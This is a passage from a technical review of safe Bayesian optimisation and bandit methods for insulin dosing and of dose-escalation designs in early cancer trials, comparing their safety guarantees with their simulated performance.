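$$\mu_{n-1}(x_n,d) \pm \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x_n,d)$$

Here $\mu_{n-1}$ is the estimate, $\sigma_{n-1}$ is its uncertainty, and the multiplier $\beta_n$ sets the level of confidence. ESCADA narrows an interval further if the steepness limit and the interval of a neighbouring dose rule out part of it. The resulting interval runs from $l_n$ to $u_n$.

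Next comes the expansion. A dose $d'$ enters the safe set for this context if some dose $d$ already in it satisfies both

$$l_n(x_n,d) - K\,q(d,d') \ge T_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad u_n(x_n,d) + K\,q(d,d') \le T_{\max}$$

The distance $q$ comes from the kernel, so it is small between doses that are similar under the kernel. For insulin, Demirel and colleagues note that the plain difference in units works as the distance, provided that $K$ is far above the amount by which one unit lowers the patient's glucose. The rule checks both limits for higher and lower doses alike, so it doesn't use the fact that more insulin never raises glucose.

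As described earlier, ESCADA picks from the safe set the dose whose estimate is closest to the target, among those whose interval contains the target. If no interval contains the target, every permitted dose is very probably off target, and ESCADA instead picks the dose with the widest interval among the permitted doses on a fixed grid.

The breakfast example shows why the fallback matters. Suppose that only the steepness limit determines the intervals for untested doses. After the measurement at 4 units, the interval at 4.8 units is 120 to 180, so no permitted dose can be expected to reach the target of 112.5. ESCADA then has to try the most uncertain dose, and 4.8 and 3.2 units are tied. If it tries 4.8, the safe set extends to 6.08 units, where the interval is 96 to 180 and includes the target. From then on, ESCADA chooses doses to reach the target and explores only as a side effect. If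 it tries 3.2 instead, the patient gets a worse dose and the safe set doesn't extend to higher doses.

Demirel and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every dose keeps the expected glucose between the limits. They assume a valid steepness limit, valid intervals and an initial safe set for every context. They also bound the regret for a patient who always eats the same meal.

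### ESCADA in the simulator

The test was the same size as the one for SALE-LTS, with 30 virtual patients, 30 meals per patient and 15 recommendations per meal, or 13,500 doses in total. The patients were 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children.

In the first experiment, the patient ate the same meal 15 times in a row, and the algorithm learned each meal separately. A dosing formula provided the initial safe dose. The table gives the share of doses that left glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dl.

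| Method | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| ESCADA without its safety rule | 1.75% | 4.9% |
| ESCADA | 0.31% | 1.5% |
| Tuned formula | 0.21% | 0% |
| ESCADA starting from the tuned formula | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The safety rule cut the rate of low readings by more than four fifths, and the results by age strengthen the case for it. The ordinary formula caused low readings only in children, after 18.4% of their doses. Without the safety rule, the algorithm also caused low readings in adults, after 1.9% of their doses. With the rule, adults and adolescents had no low readings, and children had them after 0.9% of doses.

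Tuning the formula made an even larger difference than adding the algorithm. Glucose went outside the limits after about 0.2% of doses with the tuned formula alone and nearly 0.3% with ESCADA starting from that formula. ESCADA produced fewer low readings and more high ones, which is probably better because lows are the more immediate danger. It also lowered average glucose from 124 to 116 mg/dl and the standard deviation from 18 to 12.5. For a patient whose formula is already well tuned, these results are evidence that ESCADA controls glucose more closely, but not that it reduces unsafe doses.

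#### An unsafe start

The safety proof assumes that the starting dose is safe, but the ordinary formula sometimes gave an unsafe one. ESCADA still did far better than the formula. Demirel and colleagues show three meals for which the first dose was unsafe and the algorithm gradually found safe doses.

The expansion rule alone doesn't explain this recovery. If the starting dose gives an expected glucose of 200 mg/dl and the interval contains that value, the interval's upper end is above 180, so ESCADA can't use that dose to certify any neighbour as safe. Perhaps the starting set contained other doses that were safe, or the early intervals were too narrow and missed the true value. The recovery is encouraging, but it occurred in a simulator and the proof doesn't guarantee it.

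#### Mixed meals

In the second experiment, the patient went through all 30 meals before eating the first one again. The algorithm could now use what it learned from one meal for the others. The safety rule's advantage shrank. Low readings followed 0.10% of doses without the rule and 0.05% with it, or about 14 and 7 of the 13,500 doses. High readings followed 0.6% of doses in both cases.

This is probably because the algorithm starts with no data only once per patient, instead of 30 times. The rule still helped in a Thompson sampling version that Demirel and colleagues also tested, where it reduced low readings from 1.07% to 0.07%. Its benefit depends on how much risk the algorithm's exploration carries without it. The two safe versions performed about equally well, but Thompson sampling can recommend different doses for the same patient, meal and history, while ESCADA always recommends the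 same dose, which is easier to explain to a doctor.

#### Comparison with GP-UCB

The UCB algorithm that Demirel and colleagues ran with three different scores was GP-UCB, which combines the UCB rule with a Gaussian process. If $y$ is the glucose reading and $T$ the target, the scores were

$$-\ln(|y-T|+1), \qquad 1-e^{|y-T|/20}, \qquad -|y-T|$$

On the mixed meals, GP-UCB left glucose above 180 mg/dl after 17.9%, 8.0% and 2.2% of doses, in addition to the low readings reported earlier. ESCADA's choice rule without the safety mechanism did so after 0.6% of doses.

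The first score has a sharp peak at the target, and a Gaussian process that assumes a smooth curve learns such a peak badly, even though the glucose curve is smooth. All three scores also ignore whether glucose is above or below the target. Glucose levels of 92.5 and 132.5 mg/dl are both 20 mg/dl off target and get the same score, so a safe version of GP-UCB would generally need a second model for glucose. The comparison is a good reason to choose the score carefully, but it can't show how a safe UCB algorithm would perform, because GP-UCB had no safety rule.

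#### Comparison with a clinician

Demirel and colleagues also compared ESCADA with a clinician on five virtual adults, using the same method as the SALE-LTS test. The clinician did slightly worse than the dosing formula, and ESCADA did clearly better than both. The clinician was a single dietician who saw only lists of numbers. In a clinic, she could have asked about the patient's exercise, illness or earlier lows, and adjusted the dose after the next reading. The experiment therefore supports ESCADA as a calculating aid but doesn't show whether it would outperform ordinary care.

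### An insulin method without a steepness limit

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, keep the dose inside the safe set with a penalty that grows near its edge. Their method fits one Gaussian process to a score for poor glucose control over the six hours after a meal. It fits another to the safety margin, which is the lowest glucose after the meal's peak minus 70 mg/dl. The next dose is the one that minimises

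$$A(d) - \tau \ln\big(\mu_{n-1}(d) - \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(d)\big)$$

Here $A(d)$ is an exploration score for glucose control, where lower is better, and $\mu_{n-1}$ and $\sigma_{n-1}$ are the estimated safety margin and its uncertainty. The expression in brackets is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the margin.

With $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in the insulin test, the penalty adds −0.37 to the total for a pessimistic margin of 40 mg/dl and +0.46 for a margin of 0.01 mg/dl. The penalty grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, so the method never chooses a dose that it can't certify. When the margin is large, the penalty changes slowly and the exploration score can determine the dose.

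The researchers tested the method on ten virtual adults from the UVa/Padova simulator. Each ate 80 g of carbohydrate at every meal and started with 0.5 units of insulin. The method found the best dose within five meals for every patient. Some sensor readings fell below 70 mg/dl because of measurement noise, but the true glucose never did.

Starting at 0.5 units leaves the first meal almost untreated, because an 80 g meal needs about 6.7 units at a carbohydrate ratio of 12 g per unit. The method counts high glucose as poor control but sets no limit on it, whereas ESCADA's two limits would exclude such a start. The test was also easier than ESCADA's because it used one meal size and included no children, the only patients in whom ESCADA caused low readings.

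Two of the comparison methods caused dangerously low blood glucose. One multiplied its exploration score by the estimated probability that a dose was safe, and gave doses that Krishnamoorthy and Doyle say would be fatal in a real patient. The other used a logarithmic penalty, like the new method, but applied it to the estimated safety margin without subtracting the uncertainty, and caused severe hypoglycaemia at the second meal. A SafeOpt variant that used the pessimistic margin, with the uncertainty subtracted, performed much like the new method. The protection therefore seems to come from the pessimistic margin, and the penalty is just one way to enforce it.

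### Teaching the model which way insulin works

A Gaussian process with little data can learn that insulin raises glucose. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on records from hospital patients, an ordinary Gaussian process predicted the right directions for the effects of insulin and carbohydrate in only 67.8% of predictions for type 1 diabetes and 59.4% for type 2. A program that relies on such a model may reduce the insulin dose when glucose is high.

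Their remedy is to constrain the model during training:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial u} < 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial c} > 0$$

The predicted glucose $\hat y$ must decrease with the insulin dose $u$ and increase with the carbohydrate $c$. The model is the sum of a straight line and a flexible curve. Training makes the line fall steeply enough with insulin to outweigh any rise the curve could produce. With this constraint, nearly 100% of the predictions changed in the right direction, and the average error after meals in type 2 diabetes fell from 41 to 34 mg/dl.

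Cai and colleagues tested the full method on ten virtual adults whose carbohydrate counts were wrong by up to 30%. An ordinary formula chose the mealtime doses for two days, and the method took over for the next two. Median time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl was 90%, compared with 86% when the formula continued. When the patients' background insulin was a fifth too low, the median was 85% with the method and 72% with the formula. When it was a tenth too high, time in range was about the same with either, and the small difference in time below 70 could easily be chance.

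They also ran the method on the past records of 40 people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. Its mealtime doses were within 20% of the doctors' doses for 65% of decisions in type 1 and 73% in type 2. The patients had taken the doctors' doses, so nobody knows what the method's doses would have done where they differed.

This method penalises predicted lows more heavily than highs, limits changes to 3 units from the previous dose for the same kind of meal, and caps the total, but it doesn't build a certified safe set. The fixed 3-unit limit protects some patients much better than others. A 3-unit increase lowers glucose by 45 mg/dl in a patient whose glucose falls 15 mg/dl per unit, but by 150 mg/dl in one whose glucose falls 50 mg/dl per unit. Knowing that insulin lowers glucose doesn't help with this, because a model can still badly underestimate by how much.

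Another approach adds a safety check to a controller that delivers insulin throughout the day. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) uses conformal calibration, which sets the margin of error from the errors of earlier predictions. If 95% of past forecasts were within 30 mg/dl of the truth, for example, the margin could be 30 mg/dl. The system reduces or rejects a dose if the forecast minus the margin is too low. In the UVa/Padova simulator, it reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia by more than 60% compared with other controllers. The method doesn't require a limit on the steepness of the dose-response curve, but its margin is reliable only while the patient's days resemble those in the calibration data.

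### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

#### A steepness limit that is too low

If one unit lowered glucose by 50 mg/dl in the patient from the breakfast example, instead of the assumed maximum of 25, the learner would measure 150 ± 10 mg/dl at 4 units and certify 4.8 units, where it would measure 110 ± 10. From that measurement it would certify 6 units, but the true average at that dose would be 50 mg/dl, which is level 2 hypoglycaemia.

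The learner certifies the dangerous dose without clear evidence from the two measurements that its limit is wrong. The average could be 140 mg/dl at 4 units and 120 mg/dl at 4.8, a fall of 20 mg/dl over 0.8 units, which is exactly 25 mg/dl per unit and therefore still consistent with the limit.

The next dose depends on the algorithm. ESCADA would probably stay near 4.8 units, since that dose already brings glucose close to the target. StageOpt's first stage tries uncertain doses to expand the safe set, so it might well give 6 units. A learner that also used the fact that insulin never raises glucose would put the patient in more danger, because it would certify 6.8 units as safe after the first measurement. At that dose, the true average glucose would be 10 mg/dl, which is life-threatening.

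Setting the limit too high is safer but slower. If the designer chooses 50 and the true figure is 15, the learner needs five measurements instead of three to certify that the ideal dose is safe.

#### A misleading kernel

The width of the intervals depends on the kernel. In the earlier example of a single reading at 4 units, a correlation of 0.8 between 4 and 5 units left an uncertainty of about 20 mg/dl at 5 units. With the same data, a kernel with a correlation of 0.99 would halve the uncertainty to about 10 mg/dl.

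The proofs also need a bound $B$ on the curve's norm, a number that is larger for curves with bends that the kernel treats as unlikely. One common formula for the interval's multiplier is

$$\beta_n = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the random variation and $\gamma_{n-1}$ measures how much the earlier rounds could reveal about the curve. With $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma_{n-1} = 3$ and a 5% risk of error, the second part is about 3.7. If $B$ is 10, the interval extends 13.7 standard deviations to each side. If the designer guesses 2.5, it extends only 6.2.

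No one has a reliable way to find $B$ for a patient. A doctor may have a good idea of how much one unit of insulin can lower glucose, but this doesn't determine the norm. With the most common kernel, a curve that is never steeper than 25 mg/dl per unit still has an infinite norm if it has a corner. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns realistic practical knowledge into a usable number.

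Fiedler and colleagues found that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations, instead of the formula. To test the effect on safety, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial curve with a norm of 10. With a multiplier of 2, it tried an unsafe action in 2,862 runs. With a formula similar to the one above, it never did so when given the correct norm, but it did so in 1,338 runs when the norm was set to 2.5. The chosen risk of 1% would allow about 100.

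ESCADA's simulator results probably depend on a similar shortcut. Its proof uses an older formula with very large constants. With a 5% risk of error and an information term of 1, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by at least 90 in the first round. If the uncertainty at some dose were 3 mg/dl, the interval would extend at least 270 mg/dl to each side, and the learner could never certify a dose as safe. The safe set did grow in the simulator, so the intervals there were probably much narrower than the proof requires. The low rate of unsafe doses is still evidence about those simulated patients, but the proof doesn't explain it.

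#### Separating safety from the model

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO that doesn't use the Gaussian process for safety at all. It certifies an action from a single reading $y$, a steepness limit and a limit $E$ on the random variation:

$$y - E - K\,|a - a'| \ge h$$

LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified actions to try, so a bad kernel can slow learning but can't cause LoSBO to certify an unsafe action. If $K$ and $E$ are right, the safety guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. LoSBO also explored well in tests, though the paper doesn't prove that it always will.

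LoSBO suits machines with small, well-understood measurement errors better than it suits people's blood glucose, which can vary too much for a small $E$. With a reading of 150 mg/dl and $E = 20$, the learner can certify steps of 0.4 units. But if glucose varies with a standard deviation of 20, $E$ has to be about 60 to cover nearly every reading. The range from $y - 60$ to $y + 60$ is then 120 mg/dl wide, while the safe range from 70 to 180 is only 110 wide, so the learner cannot certify any dose from a single reading.

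It also leaves the choice of $K$ to the designer. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating $K$ from the patient's own data doesn't solve this problem, because the learner would need a safe set before it could collect the data.

#### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gaussian process and estimates the norm as data arrive. The algorithm generates many random curves that agree with the readings so far, calculates the norm of each and uses one of the largest as its bound. It never lowers the bound. *PACSBO* (2024) presents an earlier method with the same aim.

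More certainty requires more curves. For 99% confidence that the bound has at least a 90% chance of being high enough, the algorithm needs 64 curves. The intervals can also fail for reasons other than a bound that is too low. If each of these two kinds of failure has a 5% chance of happening, the probability that all doses are safe is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

This works only if the true curve's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves. For a patient, that means the real response must be no more unusual than the random curves, and a few readings can't establish this. A patient whose glucose falls gently at doses up to 6 units and sharply above that would look ordinary until the learner tried a higher dose. Tokmak and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and a real pendulum, not on patients. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications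 for control* (2025) argues that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this kind are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

#### The wrong meal

Even with a correct dose-response curve, an algorithm can recommend an unsafe dose if the context is wrong. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests algorithms for this problem on simulated patients whose stated carbohydrate intake differs from what they eat, with errors that have a standard deviation of 32 g. At a ratio of 12 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, a patient who overstates a meal by 32 g gets a dose that would be safe for the reported meal but is about 2.7 units too high for the actual one. If each unit lowers glucose by 25 mg/dl, the extra insulin lowers it by about 67 mg/dl, enough to take a patient from the target of 112.5 mg/dl to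 about 46.

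## Dose escalation in early-phase trials

Cancer researchers had to give patients untried doses long before safe bandit algorithms existed. A phase I trial is usually a drug's first test in people. In oncology, its main aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose probability of causing a serious toxic reaction stays within a chosen limit. *GUIP1*, a paper on software for such trials, gives 20% to 33% as the usual limit. The limit can be this high because patients in first-in-human cancer trials have no other treatment left.

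An early-phase trial starts with a low dose and raises it step by step, which is called dose escalation. A traditional escalation design is used to find a dose for the next trial. Unlike a bandit algorithm, it does not take into account how much the drug helps the participants.

### The 3+3 rule

The simplest design treats patients three at a time. The starting dose comes from animal studies or experience with the drug in other diseases, according to *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*. If none of the three patients has a serious toxic reaction, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a serious reaction. Two or more serious reactions among the three or six patients at a dose rule it out. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest one at which no more than one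 patient in six had a serious reaction.

A nurse can apply this rule without a computer, which partly explains its popularity. In one count of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008, cited in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, 96.7% used the rule. Its share has since fallen, but 74% of the trials from 2020 to 2022 reviewed in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* still used it.

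Small cohorts make the rule unreliable. If a dose causes reactions in a share $p$ of patients, the probability that the trial moves past it is

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \times (1-p)^3$$

Under the 3+3 rule, a dose that harms 45% of patients still passes 23% of the time, and the next patients then get an even higher dose, while a dose that harms only 20% fails 29% of the time. The rule also bases each decision only on the three or six patients at the current dose, without using results from other doses.

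### Continual reassessment and overdose control

John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher published a design with a memory in 1990, 25 years before SafeOpt. Their continual reassessment method starts from a guess $s_k$ at the toxicity of each dose $k$, then uses every outcome so far to adjust a single number $a$:

$$p_k = s_k^{\,a}$$

Suppose the guesses for four doses are 5%, 15%, 30% and 45%, and $a$ starts at 1. If early patients react more often than expected, $a$ might fall to 0.7. The estimates then rise to 12%, 27%, 43% and 57%. A reaction at one dose therefore changes the estimates for all of them. The next patients get the dose whose estimate is closest to the target. With a target of 30%, the method would step down from the third dose to the second.

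Continual reassessment picks the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target, so it treats a dose above the target as no worse than one equally far below it. In a simulation in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, the toxicity target was 35% and the two nearest doses had toxicities of 20% and 45%. Continual reassessment gave 58% of patients the more toxic dose because its toxicity was closer to the target.

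Escalation with overdose control, introduced in 1998, removes this symmetry. It permits a dose only if

$$\Pr\big(p_k > L \mid \text{data}\big) \le \alpha$$

where $L$ is the toxicity limit and $\alpha$ is a cap, often 25%. The next patients get the highest dose that satisfies this. In a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib, which *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes, the limit was 33% and the cap 25%. The researchers settled on 750 mg, for which the estimated probability of being too toxic was 7.3%. Some versions start with a lower cap and raise it as data accumulate.

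The permitted doses are effectively a safe set. But capping the chance that each chosen dose is too toxic at 25% is much weaker than the guarantees in the bandit literature, which often limit the chance of any unsafe choice in a whole trial to 5% or less. If 16 cohorts all got doses exactly at the cap, and the model were right, about four of them would get a dose that is too toxic.

In June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a proposal to use escalation with overdose control and imposed a variation of the traditional step-by-step design instead. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (2015), by Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, describes the decision and reports simulations in which overdose control performed better than the imposed design, though André Rogatko is one of the method's inventors.

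### One cohort under both rules

Suppose statisticians think a new drug is equally likely to be mild, moderate or harsh. If it is mild, the first dose causes toxic reactions in 5% of patients and the second dose in 10%. If it is moderate, the figures are 10% and 20%, and if it is harsh, 20% and 40%. The toxicity limit is 33% and the cap is 25%.

The second dose is too toxic only if the drug is harsh. Before the trial, the probability of that is one in three, which is above the cap, so the first three patients get the first dose. If none of them reacts, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that the drug is harsh:

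$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.95^3 + 0.9^3 + 0.8^3} = \frac{0.512}{2.098} \approx 24\%$$

This is just below the cap, so the next cohort can have the second dose. The table compares the two rules for each result.

| Reactions in three patients | 3+3 rule | Probability that second dose is too toxic | Overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move to second dose | 24% | Move to second dose |
| 1 | Three more at first dose | 50% | Stay at first dose |
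| 2 | Reject first dose | 74% | Stay at first dose |

After one reaction in the first three patients, both rules give three more patients the first dose. If none of them reacts, the 3+3 rule raises the dose. Overdose control doesn't, because one reaction in six patients still leaves a 40% probability that the drug is harsh. It would raise the dose if only one of 12 patients had reacted, which would lower that probability to 22%.

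In the last row, overdose control keeps giving a dose to which two of three patients reacted, because none of the three descriptions puts that dose above the limit. Standard overdose control has the same problem because it assumes that the maximum tolerated dose lies between the lowest and highest doses in the trial (*Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control*, 2017). Under that assumption, no amount of data can rule out the lowest dose, so the trial needs a separate stopping rule.

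Real designs use a continuous range of curves, but they still need some curve to link the doses. Mander and Sweeting (2015), in *A product of independent beta probabilities dose escalation design*, do without one in trials that combine two drugs. They estimate the toxicity of each combination separately and assume only that it rises with either dose. This avoids errors from assuming the wrong curve shape. But good results at low doses then provide no evidence about higher ones, so the trial has to treat some patients beyond the estimated safety boundary to find out whether the boundary should move.

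### SEEDA and C3T-Budget

Bandit designs also aim to help the people in the trial. SEEDA maximises the number of patients for whom the drug works while keeping average toxicity over the whole trial below a limit with high probability. It treats the patients as a single population, so it uses no context about individual patients.

After a burn-in that gives every dose once, SEEDA estimates $a$ in the same kind of toxicity curve that continual reassessment uses. It admits dose $k$ if

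$$s_k^{\,\hat a + m} \le L$$

where $m$ is a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as patients accumulate. The algorithm then applies a UCB rule for benefit to the admitted doses.

SEEDA's margin works in the opposite direction from the one in a safe set, so it keeps a dose until the data show it to be unsafe. For example, a dose with $s_k = 0.40$ and an estimate $\hat a$ of 1 has an estimated toxicity of 40%. Adding a margin of 0.3 to the exponent lowers this to 30%, so SEEDA admits the dose under a limit of 35%. A cautious rule, like that of a safe set, would subtract the margin, get 53% and exclude the dose until the data showed it to be safe.

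The main simulation had six doses, two of them unsafe, with toxicities of 45% and 60%. Each simulated trial had 300 cohorts of three, or 900 patients. SEEDA gave an unsafe dose to 17% of them, about 155 people, compared with 45% for an ordinary UCB algorithm and 23% for the 3+3 rule. SEEDA still met its constraint, which limited average toxicity to 35%. Its average, calculated from the share of patients at each dose, was about 20%, because the many patients on safe doses offset those on unsafe ones.

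SEEDA drops a dose much faster when it is clearly dangerous. In another test, with benefit curves from a real dataset and simulated toxicity, doses with toxicities of 60% and 80% each went to about one cohort in 300, which is no more than the burn-in requires. The dose with 45% toxicity stayed in use longer because it was close to the limit.

A variant called SEEDA-Plateau assumes that benefit rises with dose and then levels off, as it does for many newer cancer drugs. In the main simulation, four doses worked equally well, and two of these were safe. SEEDA recommended the two about equally often, while SEEDA-Plateau recommended the lower, less toxic one in 87% of trials.

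C3T-Budget extends the approach to different groups of patients by fitting a separate toxicity curve to each, with the same optimistic margin. It also limits average toxicity in each group separately, so low toxicity in a robust group can't offset high toxicity in a sensitive one.

Lee and colleagues simulated a trial with a budget of 400 places and 1,200 arriving patients from three groups. Their algorithm picks a dose for each arrival, then decides whether to enrol the patient based on how much one more result would narrow the estimate for that patient's group. In the simulation, the drug barely worked in the largest group. Once this was clear, the algorithm stopped enrolling from that group and gave the remaining places to the other two.

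| Design | Drug worked | Toxic reaction | Wrong final recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3T-Budget | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Contextual UCB | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| 3+3 rule in each group | 31% | 15% | 80% |

These results make C3T-Budget look better than it is because, as Chien and colleagues point out, Lee and colleagues based its starting guesses on the true toxicities, which would be unknown in a real trial. Few trials can skip patients, since recruitment is hard, and a system that advises doctors can't turn a patient away just because their response would provide little information.

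### SAFE-T

Chien and colleagues wanted a design that protects each participant, works with about 50 people and doesn't assume a particular curve. They also object to the burn-in used in C3T-Budget and SEEDA, and left it out of their design.

#### How the dose rises

SAFE-T uses two Gaussian process models, one for toxicity and one for benefit. Each outcome is recorded as yes or no, so each model converts its unbounded output $g$ to a probability $\Phi(g)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the toxicity model, a value of 0 means a 50% risk of toxicity, and −1 means 16%.

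Each group has its own curve, but the curves can share components, so results from one group can inform another. The shared part was tiny in the tests. With the published settings, the correlation between two groups' curves is only about 0.04 if all components vary equally. This helps explain why a version with fully separate models did almost as well.

The first three participants get the lowest dose. After that, SAFE-T updates its models after every cohort of three and considers only the doses already tried in the participant's own group, plus the next one up. It permits a dose $d$ for group $s$ if

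$$\mu_s(d) + \nu\,\sigma_s(d) \le \Phi^{-1}(L)$$

Here $\mu_s(d)$ is the estimate on the model's scale, $\sigma_s(d)$ is its uncertainty and $\nu$ sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 30%, the right side is −0.52. A dose with an estimate of −1 and an uncertainty of 0.4 passes if $\nu$ is 1, because −0.6 is below −0.52, but fails if $\nu$ is 2, because −0.2 is above it.

SAFE-T explores for roughly the next dozen participants. Each participant gets the highest permitted dose if it is new to their group, and otherwise gets the permitted dose with the most uncertain toxicity. In the remaining rounds, SAFE-T chooses the permitted dose with the greatest expected improvement in benefit over the best found so far. Removing the exploration stage made the trials slightly safer but the final recommendations worse.

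If no dose qualifies, the participant gets the lowest one, and the trial ends after this happens a set number of times. This rule allows for the possibility that even the lowest dose may be unsafe, whereas standard overdose control assumes it is safe.

At the end, SAFE-T recommends one tried and permitted dose per group, using a score that weighs toxicity against benefit:

$$U = 1 - \left[\left(\frac{p_T}{L}\right)^r + \left(\frac{1-p_E}{1-E}\right)^r\right]^{1/r}$$

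where $p_T$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of toxicity and benefit, $E$ is the lowest acceptable probability of benefit, and doctors choose $r$. Take $L = 0.3$, $E = 0.4$ and $r = 2$. A dose with 10% toxicity and 60% benefit scores 0.25. A higher dose with 25% toxicity and 63% benefit scores −0.04, because three extra points of benefit don't justify the added harm. The 3+3 rule would aim for the higher dose.

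#### The simulated trials

Chien and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials in each of 18 scenarios. Every trial had 51 participants from two equally common groups. The groups differed in toxicity in some scenarios and in benefit in others, and a few scenarios had no acceptable dose. They compared methods including the 3+3 rule, continual reassessment and C3T-Budget without its option to skip patients.

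SAFE-T gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best competitor, in 16 of the 18 scenarios. It did equally well on the accuracy of its final recommendations. The 3+3 rule was safer in some scenarios, but it often stopped too early to find a good dose. SAFE-T's stopping rule helped in the scenario where every dose was unsafe. C3T-Budget has no such rule and kept dosing.

The SAFE-T results are good evidence that a flexible model can work in a small trial, but weaker evidence of how the methods rank. The researchers designed the scenarios and adjusted SAFE-T's settings by hand, although they then kept the same settings throughout. Continual reassessment and the 3+3 rule also could not set doses separately for each group, so they were bound to do badly in scenarios where the two groups needed different doses.

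#### Groups of unequal size

In one scenario, the same dose was more toxic for the first group than for the second. Chien and colleagues varied the first group's share of the 201 participants from 15% to a large majority. SAFE-T rarely gave unsafe doses to either group, whatever the first group's share. The 3+3 rule and continual reassessment gave the more sensitive first group far more unsafe doses.

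If 15% of trial participants are sensitive to a drug, 61% of cohorts of three will include none of them. Under the 3+3 rule, investigators can then raise the dose based only on results from less sensitive patients, and the next sensitive patient receives whatever dose the trial has reached.

C3T-Budget treats the groups separately, but it still gave the sensitive group more unsafe doses when that group was small, probably because its burn-in tries every dose once in each group. If there are six doses, the burn-in takes up a fifth of a group of 30 (about 15% of 201 participants), compared with 4% of a group of 150.

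#### Any dose on a scale

Trials usually fix a short list of doses in advance, and the best dose may fall between two of them. Chien and colleagues therefore extended SAFE-T to a continuous range of doses, in which the highest available dose rises by at most three units at a time. They tested this version in four scenarios, again with 51 participants and two groups.

| Scenario | Unsafe doses, first group | Unsafe doses, second group |
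|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 21% | 26% |

The final recommendations were close to the best dose in three of the four scenarios. But in the fourth, about a quarter of participants in each group, or six or seven in a group of 25, got a dose whose true toxicity was above the limit.

The size of the steps may have contributed. The fourth scenario's scale started at 0.05 units, so the first increase could multiply the dose by about 60.

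### How a guarantee and a 26% violation rate can coexist

Chien and colleagues prove that, with a probability of about $1-\delta$, all of SAFE-T's doses in a trial are safe. With $\delta$ at 5%, at least 95 trials in 100 should have no unsafe doses, so the average rate of unsafe doses couldn't be above 5%. The rate in these tests was 26%, so the proof didn't apply to them.

The main reason is the multiplier $\nu$. The proof requires

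$$\nu = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{N - N_0}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of participants and $N_0$ the number who start on the lowest dose. For 51 participants, three of them at the start, and a $\delta$ of 5%, $\nu$ should be 3.08. The tests used 0.2. With that value, a dose can pass even though the model itself gives it a 42% chance of being unsafe. The paper's appendix states the value openly and describes the theoretical one as a starting point for tuning.

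The researchers had little choice, as a simpler model shows. Suppose every toxicity rate is equally likely before the trial, as in the simplest version of the separate estimates that Mander and Sweeting use. After $n$ patients without a reaction, the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% is $0.7^{\,n+1}$. Two patients are enough to bring this below 42%, but the proof allows only about 0.1% per decision, which takes 19 patients at one dose without a single reaction. A trial with 25 patients would therefore stay at the lowest dose for most of its length.

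Even the correct multiplier would protect participants only if the true toxicity curve were a typical draw from the model, and the simulated scenarios didn't come from that model. The evidence for SAFE-T's safety therefore comes from simulation, as it does for ESCADA, and SAFE-T could be less safe with a new drug whose toxicity curve is unusual.

### Weighing harm instead of forbidding it

The design of Kanrar and colleagues has no safe set. As described earlier, it runs one Thompson sampler for benefit and one for safety. For each option it adds a draw from each, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

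$$w \times \text{benefit} + (1-w) \times \text{safety}$$

A higher safety score means less harm. The design repeats the draws many times and assigns the participant each option with a probability equal to the share of draws that option wins. Doctors could choose a high $w$ for a cancer drug, where patients may accept serious side effects, and a low $w$ for a skin condition.

Kanrar and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials with 200 participants, a placebo and three doses. The highest dose worked best on average but was the least safe, and the middle dose had the best overall score. A Thompson sampler that considered only benefit gave most participants the highest dose and had higher regret on safety than random assignment. The weighted version had the lowest regret on safety and about the same regret on the combined score, but did worse on benefit.

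#### Alopecia areata

They also replayed a phase IIb trial of a drug for alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that causes hair loss. The trial had 654 participants, five doses and a placebo. Benefit was the change in scalp hair loss after 24 weeks, and safety was the change in the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The replay assigned the first 60 participants at random, then let the algorithm choose doses for the rest. If it chose a dose the participant hadn't taken in the trial, a prediction model supplied the outcome.

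With equal weights, the algorithm favoured the middle dose, while the sampler that considered only benefit favoured the highest. Regulators later approved the middle dose because of its safety.

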